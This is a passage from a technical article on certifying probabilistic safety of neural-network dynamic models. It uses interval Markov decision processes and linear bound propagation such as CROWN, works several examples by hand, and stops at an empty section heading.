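# Bounding reachable sets of neural networks with linear relaxations for probabilistic verification

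## Random systems, regions and interval Markov models, 2000 to 2019

Probabilistic verification is the part of formal methods that computes, with proof, how likely a random system is to behave as required. Typical questions are whether a car will stay in its lane for the next fifty steps with probability at least 0.95, or how likely a robot is to reach a charging point without hitting an obstacle. The calculation is routine for a system with a few hundred discrete states. But a car has a continuum of states, and engineers often model its motion with a neural network trained on recorded data, so an exact calculation is infeasible.

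The method gives up exactness but still provides a proof. It divides the car's possible states into finitely many regions. For each region, it uses linear relaxations (pairs of linear functions that lie below and above the network's output throughout the region) to enclose everything the network can output from there. The enclosing set gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving to every other region. The result is a finite model with intervals in place of probabilities, small enough for a computer to work out the worst and best cases. Researchers in automated planning defined this kind of model, the oldest part of the method, in the late 1990s, and by 2019 control theorists had it working well on linear systems with Gaussian noise.

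### A network plus noise

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, study systems of the form

x' = fₐ(x) + v.

Here x is the current state, a list of n numbers such as position and heading, and x' is the state one time step later. The action a comes from a finite set, and each action selects a different network fₐ, a trained feed-forward network with fixed weights. The noise v is a fresh draw at every step from a Gaussian with mean zero and fixed covariance C. A network can represent a vehicle together with one of its feedback controllers, in which case choosing an action means choosing a controller. One car model in the paper has seven controllers. A strategy is a rule that picks the next action from the path so far.

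Any proof about this system assumes that f and the distribution of v are exact, so the guarantee does not cover errors in the network's predictions of the real car. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) addresses this gap for Gaussian process models by widening the bounds on the transition probabilities to allow for learning error.

The transition kernel T(B | x, a) is the probability that the next state lies in the set B, given that the current state is x and the action is a. With additive Gaussian noise it has a simple form:

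T(B | x, a) = ∫ over B of N(y; fₐ(x), C) dy,

where N(y; m, C) is the Gaussian density with mean m and covariance C. The network moves x to the point fₐ(x), the noise spreads a bell of probability around that point, and the kernel measures how much of the bell falls on B. So x matters only through fₐ(x), and anyone who wants to bound the probability over many values of x can bound it over the corresponding values of fₐ(x) instead.

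To get a finite model, one picks a bounded safe set X and divides it into non-overlapping regions, usually boxes. Each region q becomes one state. Everything outside X becomes one additional state with no way out, so a path that leaves X never returns in the model, even if it would in the real system. The image of a region, or its one-step reachable set, is the set of all outputs fₐ(x) for x in the region, without the noise.

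The probability of reaching a given destination depends on the starting point, so a starting region needs an interval of probabilities rather than a single number. For example, let x' = 0.5x + v, where v is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and consider moves from the region between 0 and 1 to the region between 1 and 2. The probability of landing in the target is about 0.023 from x = 0, where x' has mean 0, and about 0.157 from x = 1, where x' has mean 0.5. The transition interval [0.022, 0.158], rounded outwards, contains the probability for every point in the starting region.

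In general the lower bound P̌ and the upper bound P̂ on the move from q to q' under action a have to satisfy

P̌(q, a, q') ≤ min over x in q of T(q' | x, a),

P̂(q, a, q') ≥ max over x in q of T(q' | x, a).

These are inequalities on purpose. Someone who cannot find the exact minimum may use any smaller number, and the bound stays sound, which is to say that it never excludes the true value. It only becomes less informative. For the outside state, the bounds come from the probability of remaining in X: the lower one is 1 minus the maximum of T(X | x, a) over the region, and the upper one is 1 minus the minimum. (The corresponding formulas in Adams and colleagues have the outside state where X should stand.)

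### Interval Markov decision processes and the adversary

A Markov decision process is a finite model in which an agent chooses actions and the next state is random, with known probabilities. In an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), those probabilities are known only to lie within given intervals. An IMDP consists of finite sets of states and actions, labels that mark states such as goals and obstacles, and functions P̌ and P̂ that give the lower and upper bounds of the intervals. With only one action, it reduces to an interval Markov chain.

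The intervals must be consistent, meaning that for every state and action, the lower bounds over all successors sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds sum to at least 1. Otherwise no probability distribution could fit between them. Intervals derived from a real system meet this condition automatically, because the true probabilities from any point in the region sum to 1 and lie between the bounds.

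A distribution is feasible if it respects all the intervals. Verifiers imagine that an opponent, called the adversary, chooses among the feasible distributions. At each step, the strategy selects an action, the adversary selects a feasible distribution for that action, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. In *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) treat this process as a two-player game in which one player maximises the probability of success and the other minimises it.

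When the intervals come from a partition of a continuous space, the adversary must be free to choose the probabilities again each time the system enters a region. This is because the system enters at a different point on each visit, and the probabilities depend on the point. The intervals can also be read as each containing a single true probability that never changes, as Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015) point out in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, but that reading does not fit such a partition.

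Computing the worst case takes a recursion known as robust value iteration. Let pₖ(q) be the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal from q within k steps. It equals 1 in goal regions and 0 in forbidden ones, and p₀ is 0 everywhere else. For the remaining regions,

pₖ₊₁(q) = max over actions a of min over feasible γ of Σ γ(q') pₖ(q'),

where the sum runs over all successors q'. The inner minimum looks like a linear program that a solver would have to handle for every region, action and step. Sorting is enough. Suppose a region has three successors A, B and C, with values 1, 0.5 and 0 from the previous round and transition intervals [0.2, 0.5], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.4].

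Every successor first gets its lower bound, which uses 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the probability and leaves 0.4. In the worst case, the remaining probability goes to the successors in order of value, starting with the lowest. C takes 0.3, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.4, B takes the last 0.1, and A stays at its lower bound. In the best case, the order is reversed, so A takes 0.3, B takes the last 0.1, and C stays at its lower bound.

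| Successor | Value | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | [0.2, 0.5] | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected value | | | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The worst case gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the best gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Multiplying the values by all the lower bounds, and then by all the upper bounds, would give a range of 0.35 to 0.8. That range is also sound, but it is wider because it ignores the requirement that probabilities sum to 1.

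The greedy allocation is optimal because the feasible distributions form a polytope, and a linear function on a polytope takes its extremes at the corners. Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, recall that at each corner at most one probability lies strictly inside its interval, and all the others sit at an endpoint. In both columns of the table, the probability of B is the one strictly inside its interval. The result assumes tight intervals, meaning that each endpoint is attained by some feasible distribution. An example in Lahijanian and colleagues has an interval of [0.98, 1] next to one of [0, 0.05]. The 0.05 is unattainable because at most 0.02 can be left over, so it can be lowered to 0.02 without losing any feasible distribution.

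The ordering of the successors can change from one round to the next, because the values change. Another example from Lahijanian and colleagues shows two rounds. The system starts in a state S, where it either stays, with probability between 0 and 0.05, or moves to a junction J. Two actions are available at J. The first reaches the goal with probability between 0.15 and 0.20 and may also stay at J, while the second reaches the goal with probability between 0.50 and 0.56. The remaining probability goes to a forbidden state. With one step left, the best guarantee at J is 0.50, from the second action. With two steps left, the adversary keeps the system in S with probability 0.05, from which it cannot reach the goal in the remaining step, and lets it move to J with probability 0.95. The guarantee at S is therefore 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, and the most favourable feasible probabilities give 0.56.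 If the strategy were unknown, a bound that holds for all strategies would replace the outer maximum over actions with a minimum, and the guarantee at S would drop to 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425.

So far the goal has been to reach one place while avoiding another, which is called a reach-avoid goal. With temporal logic, the same methods can handle more complex tasks. In the linear temporal logic that Adams and colleagues use, the formula G(¬O) ∧ F(D) means "never be in the obstacle O, and at some time be in the destination D". A second destination adds one more term. Lahijanian and colleagues use a logic that includes the probability threshold in the formula, as in "with probability at least 0.90, reach a destination without hitting an obstacle". Cauchi and colleagues translate a formula into a finite automaton that tracks how much of the task is complete, and pair each region with each state of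 the automaton. The task is then to reach an accepting pair in this enlarged model. The computation is polynomial in the size of the enlarged model. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but formulas tend to be short in practice.

### Why the bounds carry over

The finite model is an abstraction of the continuous system in the strict sense that bounds on the model are also bounds on the system. A strategy computed on the IMDP can be applied to the real process by looking up which region contains the current state. Let p̌(q) and p̂(q) be the lowest and highest probabilities of meeting the goal from region q under that strategy, over all adversaries. Adams and colleagues state the theorem that, for every starting point x in q, the true probability of meeting the goal lies between p̌(q) and p̂(q).

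The proof is an induction on the number of steps. Write Vₖ(x) for the true probability of reaching the goal within k steps from the point x under the chosen strategy, and let pₖ(q) now denote the lower bound for the same strategy. The claim is that Vₖ(x) ≥ pₖ(q) for every x in q. At k = 0 both sides are 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere, provided that no region straddles the border of the goal. Now suppose the claim holds for k, and let a be the action that the strategy picks in q. Splitting the next state by region gives

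Vₖ₊₁(x) = Σ over q' of ∫ over q' of Vₖ(x') T(dx' | x, a)

≥ Σ over q' of T(q' | x, a) pₖ(q')

≥ min over feasible γ of Σ γ(q') pₖ(q') = pₖ₊₁(q).

The first inequality replaces the true value at each landing point with the lower bound for the region around it. The appendix of Cauchi and colleagues prints this inequality with the sign reversed. The second inequality uses the transition intervals. The probabilities T(q' | x, a), taken over all successors including the outside state, sum to 1, and each lies in its interval by construction. They therefore form a feasible distribution, so the adversary's minimum cannot exceed the value they give. The proof of the upper bound reverses the inequalities and replaces the minimum with a maximum. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of f, so the theorem still holds when networks later replace linear maps, as long as the transition intervals are valid.

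The theorem does not ensure that the guarantees are useful, since even an interval from 0 to 1 satisfies it. Given a threshold such as 0.95, regions with a lower bound of at least 0.95 certainly pass, those with an upper bound below 0.95 certainly fail under that strategy, and the rest are undecided. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, stress the same asymmetry for sound abstractions of systems without noise: failing to find a controller on the finite model does not show that the original system has none. Splitting regions into smaller ones (refinement) shrinks the undecided part, and with exact minima and maxima the gap between the bounds closes in the limit of an infinitely fine grid. But finer grids have more regions, and the number grows quickly with dimension. Ten pieces per coordinate make 100 regions in two dimensions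 and 100,000 in five.

### From planning to linear systems

Intervals were used in Markov decision processes before they were applied to continuous systems. In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, a Brown University technical report, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) defined a set of ordinary decision processes that share states and actions but whose transition probabilities and rewards differ within given bounds. Later work cites the journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000). They intended the intervals to represent uncertainty about the parameters of a decision problem, and also to cover the differences among similar states when a planner with too many states groups them together. Partitioning a continuous space is an extreme case of this grouping, with infinitely many states in each group.

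Givan and colleagues also supplied the algorithms, including an interval version of value iteration. Their convergence results assumed a discount factor, which makes each future reward count a little less than the one before. Reachability has no discount, because reaching the goal at step 40 counts as much as reaching it at step 2. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) addressed this undiscounted case in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*. They gave a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else, and sent the system from the goal into a terminal state, so that the expected total reward equals the probability of ever reaching the goal. They proved that interval value iteration converges without discounting, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the model.

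Researchers then extended interval Markov models to continuous systems. Earlier methods approximated these systems with ordinary Markov chains and bounded the error separately, using a limit on how fast the kernel can change from point to point. Lahijanian and colleagues instead put the uncertainty into the model, using the minimum and maximum of the kernel over each region as the endpoints of the intervals. In their verification study, the state moves under linear dynamics with truncated Gaussian noise in a square of side 4, initially divided into 16 regions. They refined the regions until no undecided region had a gap of more than 0.05 between its lower and upper bounds. For the goal of reaching a destination without hitting an obstacle, that took 371 rounds, 1,163 states and 51.4 hours.

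Most of those hours went into evaluating the integrals for the intervals. A synthesis study with three sets of dynamics shows the same imbalance. The abstraction took 114.8 hours and refinement took 252.6, while computing the strategy on the finished model of 4,489 states took 2.2. A further weakness of the verification study is that it evaluated the kernel at points 0.01 apart in each region, and a minimum over sample points can lie slightly above the true minimum. The theory is sound, but those numbers are close approximations to bounds rather than strict bounds.

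Lahijanian and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap between the final bounds. If no transition interval is wider than ε and no state has more than N successors, then after k steps the gap is at most ε(N + N² + … + Nᵏ). This estimate is pessimistic. With ε = 0.01, N = 5 and k = 3 it comes to 1.55, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. They preferred a refinement method that recomputes the actual gaps.

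Cauchi and colleagues removed the integration bottleneck for linear systems with Gaussian noise. They chose the regions so that the kernel has a closed formula, and showed that standard convex optimisation methods can find its exact minimum and maximum over a region. Their first test uses a two-dimensional system that should remain in a square for two steps. It compares their method with FAUST², a tool that builds an ordinary decision process and keeps the error as a separate number. The table reports the largest error over all regions, cut off at 1, and both times are for C++ versions.

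| Regions | Error, Cauchi and colleagues | Error, FAUST² | Seconds, Cauchi and colleagues | Seconds, FAUST² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 361 | 0.211 | 1.000 | 29 | 137 |
| 1,444 | 0.109 | 1.000 | 511 | 1,202 |
| 2,601 | 0.082 | 0.995 | 2,939 | 3,305 |
| 3,721 | 0.068 | 0.832 | 3,973 | 7,538 |

An error of 1 means that the bounds exclude nothing, so on the coarser grids FAUST² proved nothing about at least some regions, while the interval model already gave a usable answer. The difference grows with the horizon, because the error of FAUST² increases at every step while that of the interval model eventually falls to zero. It falls to zero because Gaussian noise eventually pushes the state out of any bounded square. The true probability of staying inside therefore tends to zero, and both of the interval model's bounds do too, because the adversary may only use distributions that sum to 1.

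A second test required a strategy, over an unlimited horizon, for reaching a green area without entering a red one. FAUST² could not handle this problem. The solution used 3,612 states and took about an hour and a half. The third test went up to eleven dimensions, with 8,190 states and about seven hours of computation. That was considerably more dimensions than grid methods usually handled, but the test was easy because each variable evolved independently and a very coarse grid sufficed.

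### Corners, and where they stop working

These results rely on a property of linear maps. If a region is a polytope with corners c₁, …, cₘ and the dynamics are f(x) = Mx for a matrix M, the image of the region is the convex hull of Mc₁, …, Mcₘ, the smallest convex set that contains those points. This holds because every point of the region is a weighted average of the corners, and a linear map sends that point to the same weighted average of the mapped corners. For example, the first matrix in the case studies of Lahijanian and colleagues sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.5x₂). It maps the unit square to the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.4, 0), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Mapping the four corners gives the exact image, and the minimum and maximum of the kernel over that parallelogram are the endpoints of the transition interval.

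The averaging argument fails for a neural network because its linear layers are separated by activation functions such as the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) and so has a kink at zero. For example, a small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ can compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁), then output their difference and their sum. It sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, |x₁|). On the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, the image is a V with its tip at the origin. This set is not convex because it contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not the midpoint between them. The four corners of the square map to the two upper ends of the V, and the convex hull of those two points is a horizontal segment that contains no other point of the image.

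The effect on the probabilities is large. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate and the target is the box of side 0.4 around the origin. From an input with x₁ = 0, the system lands in the target with probability of about 0.91. Someone who trusted the corners would center the Gaussian on the segment, at least eight standard deviations from the box, and would report an upper bound of almost zero. If the box were an obstacle, they would certify the system as safe even though it could collide with probability of about 0.91.

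For a ReLU network, we can find the exact image of the region by cutting the region along the kinks and treating each linear piece separately. This V has only two pieces. In a larger ReLU network, the image is a union of polytopes, one for each linear piece that meets the region, and the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of neurons. Networks with sigmoid or tanh activations have no linear pieces, so they can't be cut this way. Adams and colleagues consider exact computation of the image intractable, so they use linear relaxations of the network to build an over-approximation, a simpler set that certainly contains the image.

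## Linear bounds on a neural network over a region, 2017 to 2021 and since

In symbols, a linear relaxation of a network f over a region q consists of two matrices A and B and two vectors a and b such that

Ax + a ≤ f(x) ≤ Bx + b for every x in q,

where the inequalities hold for each output separately.

Researchers developed these bounds to prove that no small change to an image's pixels could change the label a classifier gives it, so their regions were small boxes around single images. For ReLU networks, deciding this exactly is NP-complete, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) notes that the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. Computing linear bounds takes little more than matrix multiplications. Several groups independently developed similar algorithms around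 2017 and 2018. Researchers later also used CROWN, the version by Zhang and colleagues, in control.

### One neuron

A neuron in a ReLU network forms a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant, and returns ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose z stays between l and u for every input in the region. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive and its output is 0 throughout. If l ≥ 0, it is active and its output is z. Both cases are already linear, so they cause no error. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, which means that the kink lies inside its range, and it needs two different lines:

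αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). ReLU is convex, so the graph never rises above this line. The lower line, αz, passes through the kink. It never rises above the graph because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely. The area between this line and the ReLU is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in α, so it is smallest at one end of α's range. Zhang and colleagues therefore set α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. The older algorithm Fast-Lin sets α to u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. On large image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues' adaptive choice certified boxes 19 to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin did.

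The sigmoid and tanh functions are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If the whole range is positive, the chord between its ends lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. If the whole range is negative, the two swap roles. If the range contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at some point d ≥ 0, while the lower line starts at the right end and is tangent at some d ≤ 0. Neither tangent point has a closed formula, so CROWN finds them by binary search. If d would fall outside the range, the chord replaces the tangent. For tanh between −1 and 1, the upper line is tangent near z = 0.46 and is roughly 0.816z + 0.055. By symmetry, the lower line is roughly 0.816z − 0.055.

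### Backward substitution

To bound a whole network, one has to combine the lines of all its neurons. Suppose an output is f = Σ cᵢhᵢ + d, where the hᵢ are the neurons of the last hidden layer, and each hᵢ lies between a lower line Lᵢ(zᵢ) and an upper line Uᵢ(zᵢ). Multiplying an inequality by a positive number preserves it, and multiplying by a negative number reverses it. An upper bound on f therefore needs the upper line wherever the weight cᵢ is positive and the lower line wherever it is negative:

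f ≤ Σ over cᵢ ≥ 0 of cᵢUᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ over cᵢ < 0 of cᵢLᵢ(zᵢ) + d.

For a lower bound on f, the lines trade places.

The right-hand side is linear in the zᵢ, and each zᵢ is a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. Substituting those sums and collecting terms gives an expression of the same form, one layer closer to the input. The new weight on neuron k is Σ cᵢsᵢwᵢₖ, where sᵢ is the slope of the chosen line and wᵢₖ is the weight from neuron k to neuron i. The signs of these new weights determine which lines to use in the earlier layer. Repeating this back to the input x gives a linear function of x that lies above f. A second pass gives one that lies below it.

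The lines depend on the ranges [l, u], so the ranges have to be computed first. In the first layer the ranges are exact, because z is a linear function of x. For a deeper neuron, CROWN treats z as if it were an output of the network and substitutes backward from it. With m layers of n neurons each, the total work grows as m²n³.

The minimum or maximum of a linear bound over the region then gives a numerical bound. If the region is a box with centre c and half-widths r, the minimum of a·x + b is a·c − |a|·r + b, where |a| takes the absolute value of each entry, and the maximum is a·c + |a|·r + b. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) uses this formula and CROWN on every region of a partition. Its network certifies the safety of a random system rather than modelling the system's motion.

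The substitution works for any operation that has linear bounds. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that derives the bounds automatically for any network expressed as a graph of standard operations, including the products of two variables that occur in Transformers. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the gradient of a network. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and the paper bounds each product of two uncertain entries with linear functions. These bounds make it possible to check safety conditions for continuous-time systems on larger networks than solvers based on exact logical reasoning can handle.

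### A network worked by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, on the box where x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

f₁ = 0.5h₂ + 0.5h₁, f₂ = 0.5h₂ − 0.5h₁.

The network returns the point (x₁, x₂) unchanged when x₁ ≥ x₂, and otherwise replaces both coordinates with their average. Both outputs therefore range from 0 to 1.

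The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₂ is active and equals x₁ + x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ is unstable. Its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and its lower line with slope 0 is 0.

In f₁, the weight on h₁ is +0.5. The upper bound takes the upper line, which gives 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.25(x₁ − x₂ + 1), and the lower bound takes the lower line, which leaves 0.5(x₁ + x₂). In f₂ the weight is −0.5, so the lines trade places. After collecting terms,

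0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ f₁ ≤ 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.25,

0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.25 ≤ f₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The gap between the two bounds on f₁ varies over the box. At (0, 1) both equal 0.5, which is the exact value. At (1, 0) they are 0.5 and 1, and the exact value is 1.

Bounding the outputs one at a time loses some of the dependence between them. The h₁ terms cancel in the sum f₁ + f₂, which equals x₁ + x₂ and so never exceeds 2, but adding the two upper bounds gives 1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.25, which reaches 2.25. To avoid this, one can add the sum to the network as a third output and substitute backward from there, so that the terms cancel before any relaxation. Zhang and colleagues mention this method for the difference between two class scores, and it works for any fixed combination of outputs.

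### Comparison with interval propagation

Interval propagation is the simplest alternative. It computes a constant lower and upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer, and takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In the example, it gives h₁ between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so f₁ lies between 0 and 1.5 and f₂ between −0.5 and 1.

| Output | Interval propagation | Linear bounds | Exact range |
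|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1.25] | [0, 1] |
| f₂ | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.25, 1] | [0, 1] |

The value 1.5 would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2 at the same input, but h₁ reaches 1 only at the corner (1, 0) and h₂ reaches 2 only at (1, 1). Unlike intervals, linear bounds have coefficients that keep some information about which input produces which value.

The V-shaped network from the previous section shows the difference more clearly. Its second output is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), or |x₁|. For x₁ between −1 and 1, interval propagation gives the range [0, 2]. The linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs, 0.5x₁ + 0.5 and −0.5x₁ + 0.5, add up to 1. Lower slopes of 0 give a lower bound of 0, so the linear bounds give the true range, [0, 1].

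Linear bounds can also run forward, from the input to the output, with each neuron bounded as a function of x before the next layer begins. This is usually looser. Xu and colleagues work through an example with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons, with these results for its single output:

| Method | Bounds |
|---|---|
| Interval propagation | [−56, 32] |
| Linear, forward | [−56, 24.29] |
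| Linear, backward | [−42, 24.29] |
| Exact range | [−33, 18.86] |

Xu and colleagues do not give the exact range, but it can be found by checking the linear pieces by hand. The forward and backward lower bounds differ because of one neuron in the first layer. It affects the output along two paths, with weights of −3.5 and +2 after the second layer is relaxed. Backward substitution adds these weights to get −1.5, then applies one line. Forward propagation fixes a line for each path before adding the weights, so it uses the upper line with weight −3.5 and the lower line with weight +2, as though the neuron's output could be large and small at once.

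For a given set of ranges [l, u], the computation time of the backward pass grows with the number of outputs, and that of the forward pass with the number of inputs. An image classifier has thousands of inputs and perhaps ten outputs, so the backward pass is faster. In a model of a car or a robot, the input and the output are both states of the same dimension, so the forward pass doesn't have this disadvantage, though its bounds are still looser. Most of the computation in CROWN goes into finding the ranges of the hidden neurons. Xu and colleagues reduce it by finding those ranges with interval propagation or forward bounds and running the backward pass only from the outputs.

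Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, describes interval propagation and CROWN as the two extremes of a scheme that sets how many layers to substitute back through from each layer. Substituting through no layers gives interval propagation, and substituting all the way to the input gives CROWN. The scheme also keeps the better of the interval bound and the linear bound at each neuron, because linear bounds are not always tighter. With lower slope 1, the linear lower bound on h₁ in the example is x₁ − x₂, which falls to −1, while interval propagation gives 0. With lower slope 0, the linear bound cannot be looser than the interval bound, and Xu and colleagues note that the relaxation is then provably tighter than intervals.

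Linear bounds can prove much more than interval propagation about networks trained in the ordinary way. Xu and colleagues tested a Transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences with 82.0 per cent accuracy. For each sentence, they tried to prove that replacing any one word with a synonym would leave the answer correct. Interval propagation succeeded for 0.6 per cent of sentences, forward bounds for 60.6 per cent, and forward bounds with a final backward pass for 65.0 per cent. On an LSTM, a recurrent network that applies the same layers to one word after another, none of the three methods succeeded for more than 0.6 per cent. When the LSTM was trained to keep the interval bounds tight, interval propagation alone succeeded for 78.2 per cent. The tightness of a relaxation can therefore vary greatly with the network's weights.

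### What limits the tightness

An unstable neuron's error is largest at the kink, where the upper line is −ul/(u − l) too high. This is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1 and about 0.09 for a range from −0.1 to 1. If the two lines are parallel, they are this far apart everywhere. Tang calls this distance the parallelogram width and uses it to bound the error of the whole network. With parallel lines, the gap between the final upper and lower bounds is the sum, over all unstable neurons, of the width times the absolute value of the weight that backward substitution assigns to the neuron. The example has one unstable neuron, with width 0.5 and weight 0.5, so the gap is 0.25.

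This formula shows how depth loosens the bounds. Large weights in later layers multiply the widths from earlier layers. Widths in later layers also grow because their neurons' ranges [l, u] are computed from bounds that are already loose. In the example by Xu and colleagues, one neuron in the second layer has a true range of [−36, 22] but a computed range of [−36, 28], which makes its width 15.75 instead of about 13.7, even before counting the first layer's error.

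Region size matters for the same reason. Halving the sides of a box around a point where a first-layer neuron has its kink also halves l, u and the width. Many other neurons become stable because their kinks no longer cross the box. For smooth activations such as tanh, the gap between chord and tangent shrinks with the square of the range.

Choosing better lines can also tighten the bounds only up to a limit. The tightest convex set around the graph of one unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and z and above by the chord. Ehlers proposed this relaxation in 2017. It is tighter than any single pair of lines, but it still treats every neuron separately. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large class of published methods, including CROWN, can do no better than the best convex relaxation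 that treats each neuron separately.

Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle relaxation to optimality on image classifiers. The boxes it could certify were only slightly larger than those from a method that needs much less computation. Attacks found no wrong label until the boxes were 1.5 to 5 times larger. Part of that gap could be due to weak attacks. But a gap also remained between the relaxation and exact solvers when they counted the images on which a network could be fooled, so the relaxation itself accounts for much of it.

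Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied this limit theoretically in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They call an analysis precise if it returns the exact minimum and maximum on every input box. Every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be computed by a network that CROWN's pairs of lines analyze precisely, but the same is not true for interval propagation. With two or more inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on some simple functions. No finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a precise triangle analysis.

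The worked network has the same difficulty, because f₁ is the average of x₁ and max(x₁, x₂). The triangle adds a second lower line for h₁ but leaves the upper line unchanged. At the corner (1, 1), the true value of h₁ is 0 but the upper line allows 0.5, so the upper bound on f₁ remains 1.25.

### Optimised slopes, joint relaxations and branching

The improvement that takes the least extra computation is to choose better lower slopes. Minimising the area is only a rule of thumb, and the best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. In the example, f₁ − f₂ equals h₁, which is never negative. The area rule sets the slope to 1, since u = |l|, and this gives a lower bound of −1, while slope 0 gives the exact minimum of 0. The quantity h₁ − (x₁ − x₂) is also never negative, but for it slope 1 gives a lower bound of 0 and slope 0 gives −1.

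Since every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, gradient descent can adjust the slopes and stop at any time with a sound bound. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) does this to estimate which inputs lead to a given set of outputs. It guides the search with random samples, but the bounds hold for every input because the samples only influence the choice of slopes. For given ranges [l, u], optimised slopes cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation, because each lower line still lies on or below the triangle's lower edges.

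A relaxation can get past that limit only by using information that the sum z alone does not contain. Multi-neuron relaxations jointly bound the inputs and outputs of several neurons in the same layer. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes one neuron at a time but treats its separate inputs jointly, and its fast propagation algorithm gives tighter bounds than the best the triangle relaxation can achieve.

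The worked network shows why this helps. Since x₂ ≥ 0, h₁ ≤ x₁, and since x₁ ≤ 1, h₁ ≤ 1 − x₂. Neither inequality can be derived from the bounds −1 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 alone. The second gives f₁ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5, with maximum 1, and the first gives f₂ ≥ 0.5x₂, with minimum 0. Both ranges are now exact. In a large network, the number of such inequalities grows quickly, so an algorithm has to select the useful ones.

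Branching removes the error by dividing the problem into cases. Branching on an unstable neuron gives one case where z ≥ 0 and the neuron is active, and another where z < 0 and it is inactive. Its relaxation is exact in both. In the example, one branch on h₁ is enough, because the network is the identity where x₁ ≥ x₂ and the average elsewhere. But k unstable neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases. Björklund and colleagues branch on neurons because their inputs are often images with thousands of pixels, and much of their work goes into selecting the neuron whose branch helps most. On control tasks, their method runs at least ten times faster than its predecessor.

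The other option is to split the input box, which suits systems with few state variables. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that the relaxation is exact on any box without unstable neurons, and that the union of the enclosures of two halves is never larger than the enclosure of the whole. Cutting the example box into four equal squares makes h₁ stable on two of them. On the other two, its range shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5] and the gap between parallel bounds on f₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

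The axis along which a box is split affects how many splits are needed. Earlier methods cut the axis along which the output could change most. Rubies-Royo and colleagues argue that this can waste splits, since a steep but linear stretch of the network causes no relaxation error. They instead estimate how fast the range of each unstable neuron would shrink if a given side of the box moved inwards. The linear programs that compute the ranges also provide these estimates with almost no extra computation. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, this method considerably reduced the number of splits and the running time.

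### One slope for both bounds

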